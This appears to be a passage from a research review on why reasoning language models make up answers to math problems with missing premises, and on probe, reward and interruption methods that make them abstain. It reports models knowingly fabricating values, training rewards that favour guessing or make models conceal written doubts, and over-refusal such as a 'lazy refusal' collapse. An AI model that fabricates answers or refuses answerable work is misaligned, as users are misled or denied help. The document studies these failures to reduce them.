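A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the probe on examples with known labels. If it can then predict the labels of new examples, the activations contain information related to the label.

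Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs from SUM to tell answerable from unanswerable problems, using 1,000 randomly chosen tokens from each reasoning trace. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the five models.

They also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable problem higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The table compares the probe's AUROC for each model with how often that model abstained on the unanswerable problems.

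| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: AUROC | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 0.879 | 30.7% | 0.871 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 0.912 | 47.7% | 0.926 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 0.908 | 49.7% | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 0.925 | 80.0% | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 0.936 | 82.3% | 0.970 |

The probes must have flagged many problems on which the models failed to abstain. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SUM, the probe's F1 score was 0.816. Even with no false positives, that score requires the probe to detect at least 69% of the unanswerable problems, but the model abstained on only 17%. When Liu's group prompted this model for an answer as soon as the probe flagged a SUM problem, the model output "I don't know" only 30.1% of the time.

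However, the probe may simply have detected doubts that the model had already written down. Its inputs came from the trace, and a trace containing "the problem lacks sufficient information" is easy to classify. This would explain why accuracy rises as the trace gets longer, since doubts accumulate. It would also explain why the table shows the five models in the same order by probe accuracy on UMWP as by abstention rate. But that match could also arise if models that are better at recognising gaps have both a clearer internal signal and a higher abstention rate. A second classifier trained only on the words of the trace would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

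Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model represents from what it expresses. They trained two probes on seven models' responses to ReliableMath, including problems with missing conditions and problems with contradictory ones. A knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and a verbalization probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable. The knowledge probe's AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 across models, and the verbalization probe's from 0.831 to 0.937.

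In the three reasoning models, the knowledge probe worked better than chance from the start of the trace and improved little after that, while the verbalization probe improved steadily. Written doubts alone don't explain the knowledge probe's results well, because a signal that depended on them should grow as they accumulate. But the probe could have been picking up the wording of the problem, which would also produce an early, flat signal. DeepSeek-R1 had rewritten the unsolvable problems in ReliableMath, while the solvable ones kept their original wording. Removing a condition also tends to make a text shorter or vaguer. Xiros and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the text of the problem.

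Wagner ran such a baseline on general questions. On SelfAware, a standard set of answerable and unanswerable questions, probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while a classifier given only the list of words in each question reached 0.87. On the forum questions, where sound and unsound questions came from the same source, the word classifier fell to 0.59 and the trained probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. Some internal signal remained when the wording gave fewer clues, but it was much weaker.

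Liu's probes transferred from SUM, which o3-mini had edited, to UMWP, which people had edited, so they can't have depended only on o3-mini's style. But SUM's criteria closely follow UMWP's categories, so the two sets share many kinds of edit, and models write doubts in their responses to both. Tsvilodub and colleagues later applied the probe method to a small Qwen model with a broader mix of questions and found an over-abstention rate of 0.333, so the probe's signal was very noisy there.

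Research on a different question offers a useful model for the missing control. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states, another name for these internal activations, predict correct answers better than answer length, token confidence and question difficulty do. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, though they still helped separate two answers to the same question. For missing premises, the equivalent baseline would include the words of the problem, the length of the trace and the doubts written so far. Length alone might predict a missing premise well, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much when a GSM8K condition was missing.

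### Does the signal affect the answer?

A signal that reflects missing information could still have no influence on the response. Xiros and colleagues argue that when a model makes up an answer, its knowledge stays largely intact and its verbalization changes. They found that made-up answers differ from abstentions much more on the verbalization probe than on the knowledge probe. In the final responses of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, telling the model that a problem was very likely unsolvable reversed only the verbalization probe's result in 40% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 10%.

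Much of this difference follows from how they trained the probes. Every unsolvable problem has the same "knowledge" label regardless of the prompt or whether the model abstained, so training teaches the knowledge probe to ignore both. The verbalization probe learned to separate abstentions from answers, so it unsurprisingly responds more strongly to abstentions.

Changing the activations directly is a better test. Xiros's group added a vector to the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct along the directions the probes had found. Strong pushes along the verbalization direction, or along a combination of the two directions, raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to roughly 60–80%. The push evidently made the model abstain whether or not anything was missing. Abstention became selective only when the researchers limited the push to tokens where the knowledge probe predicted an unsolvable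 problem. In the Llama and Gemma models, the same method shifted the probes' readings but didn't change how often the models abstained, so at least in those models, the information the probes had found didn't control abstention.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, had more success with questions about short passages. They found candidate directions by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones. They then chose the direction that most increased the probability of replying "unanswerable". Adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them answer even when the passage lacked the information. Because they selected the direction for this effect, the effect alone doesn't show that the direction represents missing information. Its performance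 as a detector is better evidence. On unfamiliar datasets, its recall of unanswerable questions fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier. The result may still not carry over to mathematics, where gaps are harder to detect.

All of these experiments need access to activations, so they cover open models, mostly small ones. They provide no evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026.

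### Suspicion and knowledge

Whether the models "know" a condition is missing depends partly on what counts as knowing. The interruption experiment gives some support if knowing means being able to state the gap when asked. By that definition, though, a student who would spot a mistake as soon as a teacher pointed to it already knew about the mistake. A model may be able to work out that a condition is missing without having done so in the response being graded.

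A stricter reading of "noticing" requires the model to have already concluded that a condition is missing. Many suspicions don't meet this standard because they are one guess among several. In the problem about Kyle's book, for example, DeepSeek-R1 also considered that it might be a trick question. But in the same trace, after the 25% discount first comes up, the model states flatly and correctly that "there's no way to calculate the original price". Neither Fan's suspicion rate nor Gu's detection rate separates conclusions like this from passing doubts.

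A model that answers anyway may still have noticed that a condition was missing. DeepSeek-R1 may have assumed, as a pupil might, that the question called for a number. This explanation is less plausible for the models in Liu's experiments, because their prompt included instructions for abstaining.

"Knowingly" is therefore a fair description of some individual responses, in which a model writes that the problem can't be solved and then answers it. The evidence doesn't support applying the word to reasoning models in general. By Gu's stricter count, the two models didn't notice the missing condition in about half of their responses before finetuning, and nobody has yet shown how often the same doubts appear when a problem has no missing condition.

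## How training rewards answers to unanswerable problems

Reinforcement finetuning for mathematics usually uses problems that all have an answer and gives a point only for a correct one, so a lucky guess earns a point but "I don't know" never does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that on any test scored this way, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one guess has some chance of being right.

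Kalai's group focuses mainly on how developers compare finished models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Reinforcement finetuning encourages guessing more directly, because training uses the score to update the model.

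The arithmetic is easiest to see in GRPO, the training method that Gu's and Tsvilodub's groups used. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and each response gets an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model attempts Beth's intact problem eight times. Six responses give the correct answer, one gives a wrong number and one abstains. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong number and the abstention both get −1.73. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An abstention can therefore lose ground but never gain any.

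However, the training data contain no incomplete problems, so this penalty applies only to abstaining from solvable ones, where abstaining is a mistake. A model that could tell the two kinds apart could keep declining incomplete problems without losing any reward. The incentive explains fabrication only if the model carries the habit of answering over from the training problems to incomplete ones that resemble them.

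### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues tested this by training four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used the 40,307 competition problems from which o3-mini had made SUM, except for 300 that they held back. Training lasted 200 steps with 1,024 responses each, enough to go through the problems about five times. A correct answer earned one point and any other response earned zero. To every question, they added a sentence instructing the model to put "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know the answer.

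After this training, all four models declined far fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the UMWP problems to declining 8%. The other three models ended at 0% or 1% on both UMWP and SUM. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax". Even before training, the models declined too few unanswerable questions, with average rates between zero and 20%.

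The added sentence may have made the fall steeper. If it also appeared throughout the standard training, as the paper's description suggests, every problem invited the models to say "I don't know", but that answer was never rewarded. The models may have learned to ignore that particular sentence, in which case another wording might still have worked. The refusal rate also counts only the exact phrase in the box, so a response that explained what was missing but boxed something else did not count as a refusal.

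The team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones from SUM. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares standard training with this version. The first three rows show how often each model declined unanswerable questions, and the rest show its accuracy on answerable ones.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
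|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, declined | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| SUM, declined | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| SelfAware (factual), declined | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| MATH-500, correct | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| OlympiadBench, correct | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 23% → 22% | 11% → 9% |
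| Minerva, correct | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 17% | 17% → 19% |
| AMC 2023, correct | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable math problems. Some of that gain may come from learning to produce a particular phrase, because the test looked for the same phrase that the training had rewarded. But the models must have used the phrase selectively, or they would have lost far more accuracy on the tests with answerable problems.

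The 1.5B model barely changed on the math problems, though it could learn the behaviour, since it declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions after training with a 30% share of them. It probably changed so little on the math problems because training can't reward a response the model never produces. With a 10% share, each step contained about 100 unanswerable problems and one attempt at each. If the model abstained once in a thousand attempts, it would earn the point only about 20 times in the whole run. A 50% share would raise that to about 100, and each success makes the next more likely. How fast the larger models learned fits this explanation. The two instruct models, which were presumably more ready to follow the added sentence, often levelled off within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150.

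### When abstaining pays

Shi and colleagues don't work out which policy earns the most under their mixed reward, but it takes only a line of algebra. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given everything the model has noticed about it, and let c be the chance that the model's answer is correct if the problem is answerable. Abstaining earns u points on average, and answering earns (1 − u)c. Abstaining therefore pays when

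u > c / (1 + c).

On an easy problem with c = 0.9, the threshold is 0.47, so the model should answer unless it estimates nearly a 50% chance or more that the problem is broken. On a hard problem with c = 0.25, the threshold is only 0.20, so the model earns more by declining even when it estimates a 75% chance that the problem is solvable. This encourages models to abstain too often on hard problems, because a wrong answer to a solvable problem and a needless refusal both score zero, and a model that is likely to fail gives up little expected reward by calling the problem unanswerable.

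In terms of odds, the same condition is u/(1 − u) > c. If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, the odds that a problem is unanswerable are 1 to 9 before the model reads it. A clue that is k times as common in unanswerable problems as in answerable ones multiplies these odds by k, so the condition is met only when k is above 9c, which is 8.1 for the easy problem and 2.25 for the hard one. An odd phrase might make the model give up on a hard problem but not on an easy one.

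| Share of unanswerable problems in training | Clue needed when c = 0.9 | Clue needed when c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 25 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A value below 1 means that abstaining brings more reward than answering, even when the model has no sign that a condition is missing. In an even mix of answerable and unanswerable problems, a model that couldn't tell them apart would then get the most reward by declining every problem.

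The results for different training mixtures broadly follow this pattern. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable made little difference to any of the models. When 50% were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of the unanswerable test questions, but its average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Neither model came close to declining everything, so both had learned to distinguish the problems to some extent. Declining too many answerable questions may not explain the whole loss in accuracy, because the 50% mixture also contained only half as many solvable problems.

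The falls in accuracy at 10% are harder to interpret. A model that declines a fifth of a test's problems at random loses a fifth of its correct answers. That is 18 points if it would have solved 90% of the problems, but 5 points if it would have solved 25%. The fall as a share of the starting accuracy is therefore a better guide to over-abstention than the fall in points. For the three models that learned to decline, this relative fall averaged about 4% on GSM8K, 2% on MATH-500, 5% on Minerva, 11% on OlympiadBench and 16% on AMC 2023. The two largest falls are on competition problems, as expected from the threshold, although accuracy fell less on Minerva, which is about as hard for these models as OlympiadBench.

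The AMC result is weaker evidence of over-abstention than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 57% to 50%, but the 1.5B model dropped from 57% to 47% while declining only 1% of SUM's unanswerable problems, so over-abstention can hardly explain the smaller model's drop. The test also has just 40 problems, and averaging eight attempts at each doesn't remove the random variation from a single training run. The published table gives no refusal rates for the answerable tests, so it doesn't show how many solvable problems the models declined.

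Training on missing-premise problems doesn't necessarily make a model worse at hard mathematics. Gu and colleagues found that it slightly raised the share of Omni-MATH problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts. Their main reward design subtracts a point when the model declines a well-defined problem, whereas Shi's treats that refusal like any other wrong answer.

Another option is to give a fixed credit, t, for abstaining on any question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend this for tests, with t stated in the question. A guess then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if its chance of being right is above t. Giving nothing for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is 3 points when t is 0.75, creates the same incentive. When a model is sure that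 a premise is missing, a guess has no chance of being right, so even a tiny t makes abstaining the better choice.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of credit in training, with experiments on MATH. Changing the amount of credit shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But a fixed credit also rewards a model for declining problems that are complete but too hard for it, so a user can't tell from "I don't know" whether the problem is incomplete.

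### Factual questions

The largest gains in Shi's experiment were outside mathematics. After training with unanswerable math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. All 1,032 of the questions used are unanswerable, so the test can't detect whether a model also declines questions it could answer. It therefore can't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

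Research on search agents, which look up information before answering, shows that the concern is realistic. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning went wrong in two opposite ways. One agent trained from scratch ended up refusing 52.2% of the time, which the paper calls a "lazy refusal" collapse. Agents that had already been through supervised training kept answering unanswerable questions. Both outcomes make sense under Shi's reward, though the agents' exact reward may have differed. An untrained agent has a low c, so refusing earns more reward than answering early in training. An agent that almost never refuses rarely gets the chance to learn that refusing can earn a point.

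### Reasoning models and the models they came from

If training for correct answers suppresses abstention, reasoning models should abstain less than the instruct models they came from. Kirichenko and colleagues made this comparison in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Four of the datasets cover mathematics and science. One is UMWP. The team made the other three by taking problems from GSM8K, the mathematics questions in MMLU and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and deleting all the text before the final question. Beth's problem would become "How many cookies does each person eat?"

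The table gives averages for two pairs of models across the whole benchmark. In each cell, the instruct model's figure comes before the reasoning model's.

| Instruct model → reasoning model | Abstained when it should | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1-32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The paper reports an average drop in abstention of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, or about a third of the starting rate. Both reasoning models also abstained less on the math and science sets, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The method may have exaggerated the drop slightly. Kirichenko's team cut off the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and made the model answer. For s1.1-32B, they inserted the words "Final Answer:", which may have made the model less likely to write that there is no answer.

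These pairs don't test the effect of a reward, however, because developers made each reasoning model by training an instruct model to imitate worked-out reasoning, without scoring the model's own attempts. For a cleaner test, Kirichenko's team used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. After learning from example responses, the 8B model abstained on 43% of the questions that called for abstaining. That figure rose to 53% after training on people's preferences, then fell to 51% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the 70B model, the figures at the same stages were 57%, 67% and 66%.

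The stage that rewards correct answers therefore lowered the Tülu averages by only one or two points, far less than the drop Shi measured. The two results are compatible, because the Tülu averages cover many subjects very unlike a math exam, and the rewarded tasks included following instructions as well as mathematics. But they make it unlikely that rewarding correct answers always has a large effect. On questions that lacked necessary context, the Tülu models' scores fell most while the models were learning from examples, without any reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions.

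### Fifty borrowed responses

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of imitation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's responses to their 50 formulas with undefined symbols. They then gave the model GSM8K problems, both intact and with a condition missing. It wrote much longer responses to both kinds than it had before training, and it wrote more when a condition was missing, which the original model didn't do. It also abstained less often.

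The training examples help explain this. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so if the team used the same responses, about 47 of the 50 examples answered a question that has no answer. The responses were also long, averaging 4,757 tokens. The 7B model learned from them to write at length and then answer, and it did the same on word problems about money and running, even though the examples were bare formulas. It learned this without any reward, so distillation can spread the problem to models whose developers never used reinforcement finetuning.

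Fan and colleagues report no control experiment, so it is unclear how much the missing premises mattered. Training another copy of the model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to well-defined problems would show whether DeepSeek-R1's responses have the same effect when no premise is missing. A third copy could be trained on responses in which DeepSeek-R1 abstained. If this copy abstained more often but still wrote at length, abstention and response length would be separable.

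### Rival explanations

Fan and colleagues mainly blame length. They suggest that developers who reward correct answers without limiting response length teach models to reason excessively, and that distillation then passes this habit on. An ordinary reward does indeed not penalize extra tokens. If a model searches in rounds, as described earlier, giving up never earns a point, so training should push the chance of giving up towards zero and make fruitless searches longer. But on that account, the long responses result from never rewarding abstention, and they do not cause the invented answers.

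Gu's results support this reading. Ordinary reinforcement finetuning on missing-premise problems shortened the models' reasoning substantially, even though the reward didn't depend on length. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether information was missing. Their models' reasoning became 44% shorter and their abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average. That result alone doesn't show that shorter reasoning improved abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and the reward also covered the final response.

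Another possible explanation is that the training data resembles an exam. Kalai's group describes language models as always in "test-taking" mode, which recalls the Spanish pupils whose textbooks contained hardly any problems with missing information. If almost every problem of a certain form has an answer, it is reasonable to fill a gap with the most likely value. This would explain why instruct models also make up values, as GPT-4o did with its restaurant prices, and why three unanswerable examples in the prompt nearly eliminated the behavior in o3-mini. During reinforcement finetuning, the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the reward, because a problem affects the model only through the score its answer receives. In earlier stages, where models learn by predicting text or copying examples, the data could have this effect without any reward.

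The evidence suggests that the cause differs between models. Shi's before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make models almost stop abstaining on math problems, at least models of up to 8 billion parameters. For s1.1-32B and the distilled DeepSeek models, imitation is the more direct cause.

### Reasoning models that do abstain

Despite these causes, a reasoning model can still abstain on most unanswerable problems. In *AbstentionBench*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 95% or 96% of the cut-down GSM8K questions at every reasoning-effort setting, and on about 70% of the mathematics questions from MMLU. The cut-down questions are easy to reject, but o1 also abstained more often than any instruct model on Fan's GSM8K problems.

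Two other reasoning models from the same company differ sharply from each other. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* compares them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Developers can evidently train a reasoning model to abstain, but a model that abstains may rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

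In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The models then gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. The check would probably help less with missing premises, because a model that keeps filling gaps with the same assumption, as o3-mini did with its restaurant prices, will give consistent answers.

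The newest models vary even more in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models between 36% and 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. Much of the abstention therefore depended little on whether the correct answer was available.

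A general readiness to abstain also seems to differ from the ability to notice that a problem is flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained on the Arctic questions but rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems.

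## Methods that make models stop

A developer who wants a model to stop at a missing condition can retrain it or intervene while it is reasoning. Liu and colleagues take the second approach, using the probes they trained on SUM to decide when to intervene.

### Interrupting the model

Each time the reasoning trace reaches a word such as "wait", the probe uses the activations so far to estimate the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts into the trace a warning that information may be missing, with instructions to make no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if any step depends on a missing value. The software also cuts the reasoning short, so the model has to reply.

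Liu's group compared this with two methods that other researchers designed to save tokens on ordinary problems. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for a provisional answer at each "wait" and stops when three in a row agree. DEER stops when the model's confidence in its provisional answer passes 0.95. The table shows how often each model abstained on SUM's unanswerable problems. The last column gives accuracy on SUM's answerable problems before and after applying the probe method.

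| Model | Unmodified | DEER | Dynasor-CoT | Probe and instruction | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 24.3% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 28.9% | 56.3% | 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 39.8% | 51.2% | 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 63.4% | 65.6% | 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 63.9% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

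Stopping early can increase made-up answers when used alone. The two token-saving methods had this effect, although fewer responses ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they kept the alarm and the early stop but left out the instruction. Qwen3-8B then made up answers to 30.3% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 16.6% when unmodified and 12.4% with the full method. With the instruction but no early stop, it abstained on 73.6%, achieving nearly all of the full method's gain. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, needed both. It abstained on 43.3% of the problems without the early stop and 26.1% without the instruction.

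Liu's group don't report a control in which the software inserts the instruction at a random "wait" in every trace, which would be useful because the instruction accounts for so much of the effect. They did test a simpler trigger than the probe, a provisional answer of "I don't know". On SUM, this was worse than the probe for all five models, and much worse for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (41.6% instead of 73.9%). On the grade-school problems in UMWP, it made Qwen3-8B abstain slightly more often than the probe did, but accuracy on answerable problems was about four points lower.

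Although the probe was not trained on UMWP, it raised abstention on that dataset from 30.7% to 54.7% for the weakest model and from 82.3% to 92.7% for Qwen3-14B. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained less and still made up answers to 39.7% of the unanswerable problems. In a later test by Tsvilodub and colleagues, however, the method did not change Qwen3-4B-Thinking's abstention rate, which stayed at 79%. Their prompt already told the model to stop as soon as it found a missing condition, which may be why the method did not help.

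### A verdict before the solution

Judge-Then-Solve, by Gu and colleagues, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. In their example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices, and wants to know how many are left. The model first reviews the given information and the question, then finds that the total number of slices is missing and concludes "UNANSWERABLE". The reasoning trace must end there, and the final response names the missing number. If the model concludes "ANSWERABLE" instead, it solves the problem as usual.

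The model first learns this layout from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement finetuning on problems from Fan's collection follows, with a reward made of four parts:

- Format: 1 point if the verdict is in the right place, and the trace stops after "unanswerable" or continues after "answerable".
- Consistency: 1 point if the final response does what the verdict implied, even if the verdict was wrong.
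- Task: 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a well-defined one, 0 for a wrong or made-up answer, and −1 for declining a well-defined problem. The model gets this part only if it has earned the other two points.
- Length: up to 0.1 points either way, for failures only. Among made-up answers, shorter responses score higher. Among failures on well-defined problems, longer ones do.

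The −1 changes when abstaining pays. Let u again be the probability that the problem is unanswerable, and c the chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Abstaining now earns u − (1 − u) on average, and answering earns (1 − u)c, so abstaining pays when

u > (1 + c) / (2 + c).

For an easy problem with c = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.47 under Shi's reward to 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. For a hard one with c = 0.25, it rises from 0.20 to 0.56. The penalty therefore has the most effect on problems that are hard but solvable, where it discourages the model from giving up. The format and consistency points don't affect the comparison, because a model can earn them with either verdict.

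The next table covers the two models that Gu and colleagues trained. "Prompt" means the untrained models, told to check for missing information first, and "plain" means reinforcement finetuning with the task reward alone. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model and method | Gap detected | Abstained | Tokens on incomplete questions | Well-defined: answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all |
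|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 100% | 91.8% | 92% |
| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 99.6% | 89.1% | 89% |
| Plain | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 99.4% | 90.3% | 90% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% |
| Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 98.8% | 94.0% | 93% |
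| Plain | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 95% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 94.7% | 93.4% | 88% |

Gu and colleagues call the drop in performance on well-defined questions mild, but they seem to have calculated correctness without the questions a model declined. One intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the questions and was correct on 89.0%, which is possible only if the second figure covers just the answered questions. On that reading, Judge-Then-Solve lowered the first model's accuracy by about 12 points and the second's by about nine.

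Both trained models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected a gap, partly because the format ties the response to the verdict. Detection improved greatly in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but in Qwen3 it was no better than with the prompt, and the model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often problems are incomplete. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, Judge-Then-Solve beats the prompt for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B when more than about 19% of problems are incomplete, and for Qwen3 when more than about 40% are. Those thresholds seem high for ordinary use. They would be lower in medicine, which Gu's group have in mind, because a made-up answer there can do far more harm than a needless refusal.

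### Penalising what follows the first doubt

A model trained with Judge-Then-Solve writes little about incomplete problems because the format makes it stop. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave the format free and change only the reward. In their method, SURE, a judge model reads the trace sentence by sentence and finds the first one that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k of n, the reward is

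r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model's trace first mentions the missing condition in sentence 10. The model gets a reward of 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and abstains, 0.60 if it continues to sentence 50 before abstaining, and 0.10 if it makes up an answer at sentence 50. A model that makes up an answer without ever mentioning the missing condition gets 0.50. A made-up answer thus gets a higher reward when the trace never mentions the missing condition, which would make such failures harder to spot.

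A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention instead of shortening what follows it. Tsvilodub's group checked for this in traces about unanswerable questions. In the three models with about 4 billion parameters, the first mention stayed in roughly the same place, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it moved earlier.

The paper compares SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also subtracts 0.0001 points for every token beyond a minimum length. All three made the models abstain more often. SURE cut trace length by 44% and raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined by 17.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives the gain as 14.7%.

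| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

The length penalty shortened all reasoning, including the reasoning needed to solve answerable questions. It also left the models less flexible. When a prompt stressed that a task was very important, models trained with SURE wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, while those trained with the length penalty wrote only 103 more.

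SURE's advantage over the accuracy-only reward is mainly that it produces shorter responses. On the questions based on GSM8K, which are the closest to missing-premise problems, the accuracy-only models solved 76% of the answerable ones and declined 71% of the unanswerable ones, averaged over the four models. The SURE models solved 73% and declined 69%. On most categories of *AbstentionBench*, the 4-billion-parameter models declined 85% of the unanswerable questions after accuracy-only training and 77% after SURE, but SURE preserved slightly more correct answers (72% compared with 69%).

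### Telling "impossible" from "too hard"

All the methods so far teach a model to decline problems that can't be solved, but a model may also decline a problem because it is too hard for the model. UnsolvableRL, by Peng and colleagues, gives the model a separate output for each case. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer or for calling an impossible problem unsolvable. It loses half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable and gets zero for other errors.

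With this penalty, a model does better to call a problem unsolvable when the odds u/(1 − u) exceed c + 0.5. Peng's group chose the penalty with weak models in mind. Without it, a model that solves one solvable problem in ten would do best to reject any problem it thought at least 9% likely to be impossible. The penalty raises that threshold to 37.5%. But the training mix also needs to include impossible problems. When the researchers applied the penalty without them, a model with 1.7 billion parameters detected only 4.2% of the impossible problems in the test, compared with 68.8% without either.

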